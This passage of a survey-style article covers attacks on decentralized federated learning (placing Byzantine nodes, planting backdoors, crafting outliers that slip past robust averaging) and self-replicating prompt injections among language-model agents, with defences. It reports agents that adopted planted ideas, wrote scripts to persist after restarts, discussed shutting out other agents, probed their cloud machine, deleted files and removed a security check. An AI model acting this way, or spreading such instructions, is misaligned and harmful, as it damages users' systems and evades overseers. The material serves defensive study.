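Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, calculate which participants an attacker would most want to compromise. Let W be the table of averaging weights, B the set of compromised nodes, H the set of honest ones and T the number of rounds. Their score for B is

(1/|H|) Σ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ, summed over honest nodes i, compromised nodes k and rounds t = 1 to T

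Each entry of Wᵗ gives the share of node k's value that reaches node i after exactly t rounds. The score resembles the sum of routes in the linear model, but it covers only the rounds up to the end of training. An attacker who knows the network can calculate it without training any models.

In a five-node star where every link has a weight of 0.2, an attacker scores 0.40 at the hub and 0.13 at a leaf over two rounds. Over 100 rounds, the scores are nearly equal, at 20 and 19.25, because the leaf's values have had time to reach every node. Position therefore matters most when training is short, or when honest training erases the attack before it spreads far. Gabrielli and Tolomei show the second case with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer. On a ring, the backdoor survived only a few links from its source.

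They used this score to choose attackers in six kinds of network, for both backdoors and general sabotage, and consistently found highly damaging positions. These positions remained effective when honest nodes used robust aggregation, even though the score assumes plain averaging. Earlier studies had often placed attackers at random or in fixed positions, and one used the last participants on the list. Some defences may therefore have looked strong because the attackers were badly placed.

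More rounds can also help the defenders. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) studies nodes that agree on a ranking by averaging. It measures resilience as the share of votes an attacker must corrupt to shift the result by a given amount, and proves that resilience improves exponentially with the number of rounds if the honest nodes stay connected. The proof doesn't cover model training.

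In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), the attacker corrupts data instead of messages. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Each node trains one on its own data, and neighbours must agree on the boundary. The learner chooses the boundary to minimise error, while the attacker changes the data at compromised nodes to maximise it, subject to a limit on the total change and a penalty for each altered value. Zhang and Zhu show that this is equivalent to a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and calculate the point at which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

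The table shows the error rates at that point for a star network and a line network, each with six nodes and five links. The attacker corrupts one node. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Data | No attack | Hub of star | Leaf of star | Inner node of line | End of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 8.5% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 28.1% |
| Spam emails | 16.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 36.6% |
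| Handwritten digits | 13.8% | 46.7% | 41.9% | 43.4% | 33.5% |

Corrupting a node with more neighbours did more damage on all three datasets. The star network did worse than the line network whether the attacker chose a well-connected node or a poorly connected one. In a separate test, the error rate slowly returned to normal after the attacker stopped.

Zhang and Zhu also tested a network of three nodes in which they doubled the attacked node's training samples from 50 to 100 and left the other two with 50 each. On handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 36.1% to 31.5%. The extra data also reduced the error without an attack, from 18.5% to 15.7%. The attack therefore added 17.6 percentage points with 50 samples and 15.8 with 100, so the protective effect was small. The attacker's total change to the data was capped, so the extra samples diluted it. An attacker who could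 alter every sample freely might benefit from controlling a larger share of the data.

### Small pushes that add up

A false value of −8 is easy to exclude. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023), in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, look instead for the smallest false value that does the most damage. The *sensitivity curve* of an averaging rule shows how far one extra value z moves the result:

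SC(z) = N × [result with z − result without z]

where N is the number of values including z. For the plain mean, the curve rises without limit as z grows. For a rule that ignores distant values, it rises, peaks and falls back to zero.

Suppose a node discards any value more than 0.2 from its own and averages the rest. In the example with five numbers, an attacker who sends −8 has no effect on the result of 1.0, but one who sends 0.81 lowers it to 0.96. Schroth and colleagues calculate which value shifts the result most under several rules, and every compromised neighbour sends that value in every round.

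Schroth and colleagues simulated 32 nodes that estimated ten numbers from noisy data. Each pair of nodes had a 70% chance of being linked, and every honest node had mostly honest neighbours. Each rule they tested generally did worst, or much worse than usual, against the attacks designed for it. They conclude that training can diverge under all of these rules, including the median, moving further and further from the right answer.

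This is consistent with the theorems on trimming. Schroth and colleagues set their trimmed mean to discard about 7% of the values at each end, to limit the loss of accuracy when there is no attack. With about 22 neighbours, that is only one or two values at each end, so a node with three compromised neighbours has no guarantee. Even if a node discards enough values, its trimmed mean is only guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest values. During training, an attacker could pull the mean towards the bottom of that range in every round, and the noise in the next gradient steps would create new low values to exploit.

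Reducing the noise therefore leaves the attacker less room. He and colleagues do this with *momentum*, where each node follows a running average of its recent gradients. If the newest gradient has a weight of 10% and the noise is independent from round to round, the typical size of the noise falls to less than a quarter of what it was. Clipping with momentum did consistently well in their tests on two networks with nine or ten honest nodes and two attackers. They used four attacks, one of which hides small shifts within the normal spread of honest updates. Schroth and colleagues suggest self-centred clipping and random switching between rules as defences against their own attack, but they tested neither.

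### Honest nodes that look like attackers

The main objection to robust averaging is that an honest node with unusual data can look like an attacker. Suppose four general hospitals hold values close to 1.0 and a children's hospital honestly sends 3.0. A general hospital that trims will discard the 3.0 in every round. One that clips at 0.2 will move towards it by 0.04 in the first round and can keep moving in later rounds. But it would also move towards an attacker who sent 3.0, because it can't tell from the numbers alone which sender is honest.

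He and colleagues tested this without any attackers. They divided the nodes into two tightly connected groups with one link between them, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Group A had only the digits 0 to 4, and group B only 5 to 9. The trimmed mean and two other robust rules reached 50% accuracy in group A, because its nodes treated the single update from group B as an outlier. Clipping did as well as plain averaging.

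Similar data can hide the problem. In another test without attackers, He and colleagues gave both groups the same mix of small colour photographs. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the models), each group's averaged model was more than 80% accurate, so a defender who checked only within each group would have seen nothing wrong. But when the researchers averaged the models from both groups, accuracy fell below 30%, because the groups had settled on different solutions.

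A second link between the groups nearly doubled γ in the digit test, from 0.015 to 0.029, but the three other rules stayed at 50%. He and colleagues also tried *bucketing*, in which a node averages its neighbours' updates in small random batches before it applies the robust rule. With both bucketing and the extra link, every rule exceeded 50%. Bucketing makes any unusual update look less extreme, however, including an attacker's, and if one of ten updates is false, pairing them leaves one false batch in five.

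The same problem appears as ζ² in the theorem on training with clipping. The more the honest nodes' data differ, the more error the attackers can cause. Clipping is a better choice than trimming when participants have different data, but the participants still need good connections to each other. Before relying on any rule, a defender can run it with only honest participants and compare each participant's accuracy with what it would achieve by training alone. In the digit test, group A could have reached about 50% accuracy without exchanging anything with group B, because its data covered only half the digits.

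## Tracing how instructions spread between language-model agents

Participants in joint training can average or trim the numbers they exchange to limit how far a false one moves their own models. Nobody can do this in the same way with the messages and files that language-model agents exchange. To judge how far a malicious instruction could spread, a defender needs to know how often it passes from one agent to the next.

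### The steps from one agent to the next

An instruction spreads in four steps. It reaches an agent, the agent follows it, the agent writes it into a message or file, and another agent reads that message or file. The fourth step is also the first step for the second agent.

Once the attacker has put the instruction in front of one agent, its spread depends on three quantities. Let f be the chance that an agent follows the instruction after reading it. Let w be the chance that an agent that follows it also writes it out, and n the average number of other agents that then read it. The reproduction number is

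R = f × w × n

If f is 0.5, w is 0.8 and n is 3, then R is 1.2. If a defender lowers w to 0.6, R falls to 0.9, and the instruction reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, counting the first, before it stops spreading. n should include readers on unapproved channels, because OpenAI found its own models using some.

Even when R is above 1, most attacks may die out early. In the first example, suppose every copy has exactly three readers. The first agent then passes the instruction to three others with a probability of 0.4 and to nobody with a probability of 0.6. Let q be the chance that the whole chain dies out. This happens if the first agent passes nothing on, or if it does but all three of the new chains die out, so

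q = 0.6 + 0.4q³

Each chain has about an 82% chance of dying out, so a tester who ran ten trials would have a 14% chance of seeing every chain die out, and might wrongly conclude that the instruction can't spread. This calculation assumes that agents act independently and that there are always new ones to reach.

When a shared memory saves incoming messages word for word, f affects how much damage the instruction does but not how far it travels.

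### Three simulated worms from 2024

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In 2024, several research groups built versions that spread between language models. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes Morris II, named after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built Morris II and tried it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA.

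Morris II attacked email assistants that keep incoming mail in a database and look up relevant messages when they draft a reply. An email with a hidden instruction entered the database. When the assistant later retrieved that email to answer somebody else, its reply could carry private data and the instruction to a new recipient. The attack depends on the database storing the email unchanged and the model repeating the instruction in its reply. IBM's *Peneliti mengembangkan 'worm' AI berbahaya yang menargetkan sistem AI generatif*, the Indonesian version of Elgan's article, adds that the researchers worked in a controlled setting and did not test publicly available assistants.

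*Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) simulated up to a million image-reading agents that talked in random pairs. The attack began with one altered image in one agent's memory. When two agents talked, one could show the other a stored image, which the other then saved, and the number of compromised agents grew exponentially. This result assumes that agents keep the images they receive and show them to others. The image file stays the same each time it is passed on, so no agent has to describe or remember the attack correctly.

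In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari studied teams in which each agent's output becomes another's input. An attacker's instruction could spread only if the models copied it into their own answers, so Lee and Tiwari tested whether the models would do this. They assumed that the next agent would receive the answer.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also describe earlier work on strings of text that force a model to repeat them as soon as it reads them. Such a string copies itself reliably, but it stops the agent from doing anything else, so it doesn't suit an attacker who wants agents to delete files or send money.

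### Six coding agents, one of them compromised

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a coding team of six agents, which worked for 30 turns each. One agent could only send messages, and it began with standing instructions to hold an idea and spread it. An automated search had selected those instructions for how well they spread.

The researchers warned every agent that its working text was about to disappear and gave it a last chance to write in its memory file. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. Only a score of 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the idea, counted as compromised.

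Two of the ideas, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The harmful ones were the dominance of one country over others and the dominance of AI over people. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

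The scoring may have missed some cases, because an agent that adopts an idea but fails to write it down gets the same score as one that resists it. DeepSeek's agents did not record the idea of AI welfare in their memory files, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to limited ability.

Agents that adopted an idea sometimes dropped their work for it. In one run, a team built on Claude Haiku 4.5 started writing software to translate whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because it had no email. In runs where the idea was AI dominance, Gemini 3 Flash agents wrote scripts to keep the idea in place after a restart. They also discussed converting or shutting out agents that had not adopted it, sometimes without the original spreader. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent went as far as probing the settings of the cloud machine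 it was running on.

The idea spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to pass it to the remaining four. Usually the idea didn't get past this middle agent, though in some trials it reached the rest of the team. The automated search had used the fully connected team, so it had not selected for ideas that spread through a middle agent. A search on the two-step network might have found ideas that spread better there.

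### A chain of agents that lose their working text

The second experiment of Papadopoulos and colleagues is closer to a large network in which agents meet briefly. In each meeting, two agents exchange messages, and the researchers then wipe both agents' working text, leaving only their files. In the first round, one compromised agent has a fixed number of separate meetings with clean agents. A language model checks whether each clean agent's files now contain both the idea and directions likely to make the agent pass it on. Newly compromised agents become the spreaders in the next round. The number of meetings per round stays the same because the simulation would otherwise grow too large to run.

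The share of meetings in each round that spread the attack is an estimate of p, the chance that one meeting compromises a new agent. If each compromised agent meets k new agents, it compromises k × p of them on average. This average is the reproduction number, and the attack can keep spreading if it is greater than 1, that is, if k is greater than 1/p.

Ideas changed as agents retold them. After several meetings, one message about American dominance had become a message about the computer system the agents ran on. Agents also mixed the idea with the helpful character described in their original instructions. The altered messages spread as well as the originals. A defender who searches for the original wording or topic could therefore miss most of an outbreak, but an attacker might also end up spreading a message they didn't intend.

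Some versions kept their content over many meetings, largely because agents copied parts of them word for word. The researchers then tested instructions to spread and also carry out one of four actions: leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency in a file, secretly marking a programmer's files, deleting files from a user's home directory, or installing software from an unknown source. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate fell slightly at the second meeting and then stayed roughly constant. An instruction to leak secrets never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, despite several attempts, but sometimes worked on Gemini 3 Flash.

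An agent can pass on an instruction without following its harmful part. Some agents that received the instruction to install software inspected the software first and did not run it. A defender who counts only harmful actions will underestimate how many agents carry the instruction.

### Why the file matters

Each agent in the chain had two files that it could edit. One was a memory file that it could consult. The other, called the soul file, held the agent's personality and goals, and the software added its contents to the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session. This arrangement follows OpenClaw, the program that the altered Cline release installed.

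The table shows what happened when a compromised agent met a clean one, depending on where the compromised agent held the instruction.

| Compromised agent | Instruction spread | Sender failed to pass it on | Receiver did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agents, instruction in soul file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agents, instruction in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

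Among the later agents, 88% stored the instruction in the soul file and 12% in another file. Weighted by these shares, the two success rates average about 50%, so the instruction can keep spreading if each compromised agent meets more than two new ones. If agents could store it only in other files, and the success rate for those files stayed at 17%, each compromised agent would have to meet about six new ones.

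Most of the difference comes from how often the sender tries to pass the instruction on. An agent with the instruction in its soul file tried in 77% of meetings, and about 71% of those attempts succeeded. An agent with the instruction in another file tried in about a third of meetings, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. Many of these agents overlooked or disregarded the instruction when they started a new session. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would therefore reduce the spread even if the agents became no better at recognising attacks.

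The agents chose where to store the instruction, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the file. An agent that already doubted the instruction may have been more likely to store it in an ordinary file and less likely to pass it on.

### Models, tasks and a warning

Susceptibility to the action instructions varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even when the researchers wrote the instruction into its soul file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its soul file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although agents built on either model had rejected the idea of AI dominance in the coding team. A model's resistance to one kind of content therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another, and more capable models are not always safer.

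Agents with no defined role were more susceptible to the instruction. Giving agents a coding task reduced the spread, mainly because compromised agents focused on the task and failed to pass the instruction on. Describing the conversation as social media also reduced it, because agents treated the messages as less reliable. Giving an agent a specific personality did not reliably protect it, and one agent told to talk like a pirate accepted the instruction in character.

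The strongest protection was a paragraph added to the clean agents' soul files, warning of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". In the tests on action instructions, it stopped the spread entirely. Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran their automated search against agents with the warning, and it still worked. This is better evidence than a test with old attacks alone, but the researchers acknowledge that their search was simple and that they did not try to optimize it.

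In many cases, a warned agent persuaded the compromised agent to remove the instruction from its files. In terms of the epidemic model, the warning lowered the transmission rate and also raised the recovery rate of agents that had never received the warning.

A defender may not need to warn every agent to stop an attack from spreading. Suppose each compromised agent meets three others at random and has a probability p of 0.5 of compromising each one. It then compromises an average of R = 1.5 agents. If warned agents become immune, warning a share v of all agents reduces R to 1.5 × (1 − v). When v is more than a third, R is below 1 and the attack dies out. That share would be too small if the unwarned agents mostly met one another.

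The warning may work less well against an instruction that isn't obviously meant to spread. An agent might treat a demand to rewrite its goals and recruit others as suspicious, but not a request to quote an email in full. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the warning on open persuasion between agents, not on instructions hidden in documents that a user had asked the agent to read.

### OpenAI's discovery during training

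OpenAI found hidden instructions of this kind in June 2026 and described them on 25 September in "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". It found them while working with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. The attack had to divert the agent from its task, and OpenAI added the goal of making the agent repeat the hidden instruction somewhere others could read it, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

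The tests used OpenAI's training environments, many of which include tools such as email and calendars. In the email case that Cross describes, the agent only had to quote the message it was answering to copy the attack. In another case, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A third attack led an agent to remove a security check from a program's build script, and a fourth led an agent through a series of Slack messages until it reposted the attack.

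The agents in the email and file cases used research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The Slack case used GPT-5.5, so the weakness is not limited to small models. CBINEWS reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, also found the Slack attack. If so, an attacker may not need a model specially trained to find attacks, such as GPT-Red.

OpenAI reported no sign of these attacks outside its simulations. It has added self-replication to the goals of the attacks it uses in training, and expects future models to resist such attacks better. Estimating the reproduction number R from these examples would require knowing how often agents copy the instruction, how many other agents read each copy and how often those agents comply.

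### Planning a route through a team

An attacker may care only about reaching one particular agent, such as the one that can delete files. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) first tested two existing attacks, Crescendo and Pop-up. Against single agents, the attacks succeeded between 37% and 77% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. Both had a 0% success rate on three multi-agent systems (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL) with every model tested.

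These figures may exaggerate the protection that a team provides, because the two tests defined a successful attack differently. An attack on a single agent succeeded if the agent clicked a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a team had to cause a harmful action, such as deleting a file. That goal is harder to achieve, which could explain some of the fall to zero.

In LangManus, a pop-up could mislead the agent that browses the web, but the attack failed because the instruction didn't reach an agent that could act on it. Liang and colleagues then planned a route that took the instruction from the browsing agent to a supervisor, then to a planner, and finally to the agent that manages files, which deleted the target file. Each agent treated the instruction as part of the job, so none of them had to adopt an idea or recruit others.

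Attacks planned in this way succeeded between 40% and 78% of the time on the three systems, across five topologies. On a research application and a financial trading application, they succeeded in 85% of tests over 20 scenarios. If four agents have to comply in turn, each must comply about 80% of the time on average for the attack to succeed 40% of the time, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41.

The attacker in this study could alter web pages or documents that the agents read, send requests through the system's public interface and see the final answers. The attacker started without a map of the agents, but Liang and colleagues found that one could be reconstructed from information in the answers about the agents' roles and connections. Keeping the topology secret is therefore weak protection, much as it is with graph classifiers when an attacker can see the target's neighbourhood.

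A planned attack can succeed even when R is well below 1. Suppose an attack needs four agents to comply, and each does so half the time. One attempt then succeeds about 6% of the time, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are easier to notice, though, and copies of one model may comply or resist together, which would make the attempts less independent than this calculation assumes.

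### How serious the threat is

*Agent Smith* suggests that one image could compromise a million agents, while Papadopoulos and colleagues had difficulty getting an idea past one intermediary. Much of this difference comes from how many steps could fail. The agents in *Agent Smith* save an image and show it again as part of their normal operation. In the chain experiment, an agent has to accept the instruction, save it, notice it in the next session and persuade another agent. If each step has an 80% chance of success, all four succeed only 41% of the time.

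Neither design is clearly more realistic. Email programs store messages exactly as they arrive and often quote them in replies, so automatic copying is a fair assumption for email. Måløy's hidden text in Copilot didn't depend on one agent persuading another either. But an agent that meets strangers online may be suspicious of them, busy with other work, or built on a model that refuses.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found no instruction that spread through posts alone. The agents were more distrustful there, and other posts diluted the message. When a post did compromise an agent, that agent's own posts did not spread the attack further. They had moderate success only on Gemini 3 Flash, with a version that used conventional malware to overwrite the agent's soul file. Estimates that multiply a success rate from private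 conversations by the number of readers on a large network may therefore be too high, since the success rate may fall as the number of readers grows.

Researchers found several attempts to spread instructions between agents on the real Moltbook, which had tens of thousands of agents at its peak, but no evidence of very successful spread. This is useful evidence about a public network with many different agents, but weaker evidence about a company's internal network, where agents may trust one another and have access to more valuable systems.

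Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present risk limited for several reasons. An instruction that spreads takes effort to find and may fail on another model, training against other attacks also helps against this one, and a simple warning works. Attackers also often have easier options. In many current teams, compromising one agent gives access to the machine that all of them share, and on a social network an attacker can simply post the same message many times. These options reduce the need for a worm, but the agents remain just as exposed to other attacks.

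Variation between models is also less reassuring for a company that uses only one. Suppose an instruction always works on one model and never on another. Then f is 0.5 in an equal mix of the two, but 1 in a company that uses only the susceptible model. An attacker only needs an instruction that works on the company's model, and a tester who reports an average over many models may hide that model's susceptibility.

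The evidence so far suggests that the risk of instructions spreading seems limited in most networks of varied agents that have other work to do. The risk is probably higher where many copies of a susceptible model load shared files automatically and can edit their own standing instructions. Recovery would also be harder there, because any agent that stayed compromised could spread the instruction again, so the defender would have to clean most of them at the same time.

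## Containing spread between language-model agents

In the formula R = f × w × n, f is the chance that an agent follows a malicious instruction, w is the chance that it passes the instruction on, and n is the number of agents that read it. Training a model to resist attacks and separating data from instructions both lower f. Limiting what an agent can write or send lowers w and n. Checks on incoming messages protect the agents that read them, while protected memory and quarantine shorten the time during which a compromised agent can spread the attack.

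Because the three quantities multiply, several weak defences can together contain an attack. If R is 2 and a defender cuts each quantity by 40%, R falls to 2 × 0.6³, or about 0.43. This assumes that an attack that gets past one defence is no better than average at getting past the others.

### Training models to resist

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained its attack-finding model by self-play, in which attacker and defender models learn at the same time. In each scenario, GPT-Red controlled a specific input, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool, and earned a reward when its attack succeeded. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training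 GPT-5.6.

Spread between agents depends mostly on indirect prompt injections, which are placed in something an agent reads while working, such as a web page or another agent's message. OpenAI reports that its latest models score above 97% on several tests of these, covering web browsing and programming tools. Direct injections are part of the prompt itself. On OpenAI's hardest test of them, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, and it failed on 0.05% of the direct injections generated by GPT-Red.

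All these figures come from the developer and describe single agents. The 0.05% figure is also favourable because GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, the same attacker later used to test it. The training can still fail against attacks that GPT-Red did not generate.

OpenAI says the training didn't reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. The main drawback was the computing power needed, as training GPT-Red took as much as some of the company's largest post-training runs. A company that only rents a model can't do this training itself, but it can choose a model that resists attacks well.

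### How often single agents fail

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. The competition is a more independent measure than OpenAI's, although AI companies helped sponsor it and some of their staff co-wrote the paper. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply.

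Attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn.

The average attempt is a poor guide to how far an attack would spread, however, because a self-replicating attack copies wording that has already worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. Suppose six agents use one such model, and a compromised agent always passes the attack to the other five. R is 0.025 if f is 0.5%, but 2.5 if f is 50%. The true value of f may be lower than the reruns suggest, because they used the same scenario, whereas agents in a team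 have different tasks, and because the attacks in the competition didn't have to copy themselves.

Using different models in a team of agents may give only limited protection. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that beat the weaker Qwen3 VL model never worked on Opus 4.5. A mixed team is therefore better protected against attacks developed on a weak model than against those developed on a strong one.

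### Keeping data apart from instructions

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training needs to be combined with system designs that stop untrusted text from deciding what an agent does. In one such design, a planning model receives only the user's request and fixes the steps in advance. Another model reads the email, but it has no tools and can return only a value of a set type, such as a date or an amount. If it must return a date, it can't pass on an instruction to forward the user's mailbox.

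This design makes agents less flexible. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a client's email requests, the agent can't comply, because the design doesn't let the email influence its steps. The design also fails if a field accepts free text, such as a summary, because the summary can contain an attacker's instruction. Nor does it prevent attackers from supplying false data. An attacker who can't tell the agent to make a payment may still be able to supply the wrong amount for a payment the agent was already going to make.

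### Limiting what an agent can write or send

Permissions still limit what an agent can do after an attack has fooled its model. An agent that can't write to a shared folder can't leave a copy of the attack there, and one that can email only three colleagues can't send it to the whole company. Preventing an email assistant from quoting incoming messages in full would block the kind of copying that OpenAI found in its simulations.

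These limits work only if they cover every route. Many agents reach tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server carries out the agent's requests. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found that some of these servers would fetch any web address an agent supplied without checking where it led. An attacker who influenced the agent could make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Google, JPMorgan Chase and three other organisations have fixed flaws of this kind that he reported, according to Stanciuc's *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026). At JPMorgan, one of two tools for fetching documents checked addresses against an approved list, but the other accepted any address.

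A working document from June, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), explains how simple checks on a server's outgoing connections fail. A domain name can point to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. An approved address can also redirect the server to a forbidden one. Syed therefore recommends checking the destination when the server connects and again after every redirect, and having the operating system limit outgoing connections in case the server's own check fails.

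Strict permissions sometimes block legitimate work, and somebody has to keep the lists of approved sites and recipients up to date. Strict permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. An agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money, so the defender has to limit whom it can pay and how much.

### Why a message from a colleague deserves no automatic trust

Syed's draft also describes *protocol pivoting*, in which an attacker uses access gained through one protocol to act through another. For example, an agent reads a malicious instruction and uses MCP to contact an internal service. It then delegates a task to a second agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. The second agent treats the task as coming from a trusted agent and may then deal with an outside company in the first agent's name. The attack can succeed even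 when each protocol works as intended, if nobody checks whether the original instruction came from someone authorized to give it.

There is less evidence that instructions spread between agents in practice than some headlines suggest. The title of Antipov's *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (2026) means that AI agents have learned to infect each other through MCP. But the flaws Stanciuc describes are in servers that fetched addresses without checking them, and fixing those flaws doesn't show that an instruction ever spread between agents in those organisations. Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security firm X41 D-Sec, considers protocol pivoting a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

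PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* describes how a flaw in Google's toolkit for building agents could let an agent with few permissions influence one with more. If the system loses track of where a message came from, an instruction from an anonymous outsider can look like an internal request. The flaw has since been fixed, and PointGuard AI, which sells security products, reports no confirmed attack on a working system.

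One remedy is to label each message with the least trusted source that contributed to it. If an agent uses an outside email to write a report, the report is labeled "outside", and a payment agent can't act on it without separate approval. But the label also spreads. After a few weeks, most files may carry it, and staff who have to approve almost every action may stop reading the requests carefully.

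Defenders can't rely on the protocols alone to contain attacks. A major revision of MCP in July 2026 removed some older risks, such as session hijacking, but left developers to build important security boundaries, as Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri explain in *The New MCP Specification*.

### Checking messages between agents

A defender can also have another model review each message before the recipient acts on it. This can fail if the reviewer sees only one message at a time. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious agent can hide instructions among harmless messages in a longer A2A conversation. The reviewer also has to read the malicious text, so the same attack may fool it, especially if it uses the same model as the agents.

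Graph-based detectors analyze the whole pattern of messages between agents. G-Safeguard, for example, turns the messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which a graph neural network uses to score how suspicious each agent is. It then cuts links to the agents it flags.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, argue that this overlooks agents that started out honest but now repeat the attack. Their detector, INFA-Guard, gives every agent two scores, one for being an original attacker and one for being infected. To spot agents that have changed, it uses each agent's latest reply, how much that reply differs from the previous one, and the average of all the agent's replies.

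INFA-Guard also assumes that an infected agent must have caught the attack from a neighbour. During training, it therefore adds a penalty for each agent's infection score p:

penalty = p × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

Here a is the highest attacker score among the agent's neighbours, and b is their highest infection score. If p is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52, which makes the detector less likely to label an agent infected when its neighbours all have low scores. If a is 0.9 and the other values stay the same, the penalty is less than 0.01.

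This rule relies on an accurate map. If two agents share a file that the map doesn't show, one can infect the other without appearing to be its neighbour, and INFA-Guard may treat the infection as a false alarm.

INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. It leaves an infected agent in place but has a language model rewrite its reply, so that the agent can recover as it receives honest messages. In a preliminary test, dealing only with the attackers left attack success 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tools.

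The table shows the results when attackers planted false information in some agents' memories. The agents were connected at random and talked for three rounds. "Attack success" here means the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers. The last column shows how much text the defence read, as a percentage of what the agents read.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Qwen3-235B | Extra text read |
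|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 44.0% | 0% |
| G-Safeguard | 18.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AgentSafe (access control) | 24.3% | 47.7% | 36% |
| AgentXposed-Guide (questions and redirects suspects) | 27.0% | 46.0% | 66% |
| AgentXposed-Kick (questions and ejects suspects) | 25.3% | 44.0% | 65% |
| Challenger (agents question each other) | 28.0% | 54.3% | 52% |
| Inspector (separate reviewer) | 25.5% | 34.0% | 227% |
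| INFA-Guard | 6.1% | 8.7% | 7% |

On Qwen3-235B, three of the defences, including AgentSafe, did worse than no defence. The best choice also depended on the attack. When the attack used malicious tools on the same model, AgentSafe cut attack success from 14.3% to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

INFA-Guard may outperform G-Safeguard mainly because it replaces attackers and corrects infected agents' answers, which directly lowers measured attack success, rather than because it stops more spread. Both defences seem to have nearly stopped the spread. On GPT-4o-mini, attack success with G-Safeguard was 17.3% after the first round and rose by less than one percentage point over the next two, while with INFA-Guard it was 6.1% in every round.

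The comparison with undefended agents also favors the defense. GPT-4o, which is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the replies and was instructed to give the correct answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better model answering the question.

INFA-Guard needs labelled examples of attacks for training and must observe at least one round of conversation before it can act. Zhou and colleagues tested it only on teams under attack, so the results don't show how often it would disrupt honest work. They also didn't test attacks designed to evade it. Because the detector is a graph neural network, an attacker might be able to mislead it by changing the messages of a suspect's neighbours.

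Replacing an agent is easy in these tests because all the agents answer the same question. In a team with specialised roles, replacing the only agent that can issue refunds with a copy of the agent that writes reports would stop refunds.

### Protecting memory and quarantining agents

In the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, instructions spread much more often from the file that sets an agent's goals than from an ordinary memory file. A defender can make the goals file read-only and let agents save notes elsewhere, with a record of where each note came from. The operating system should enforce the read-only restriction, because an agent that can run commands might otherwise change the file's permissions.

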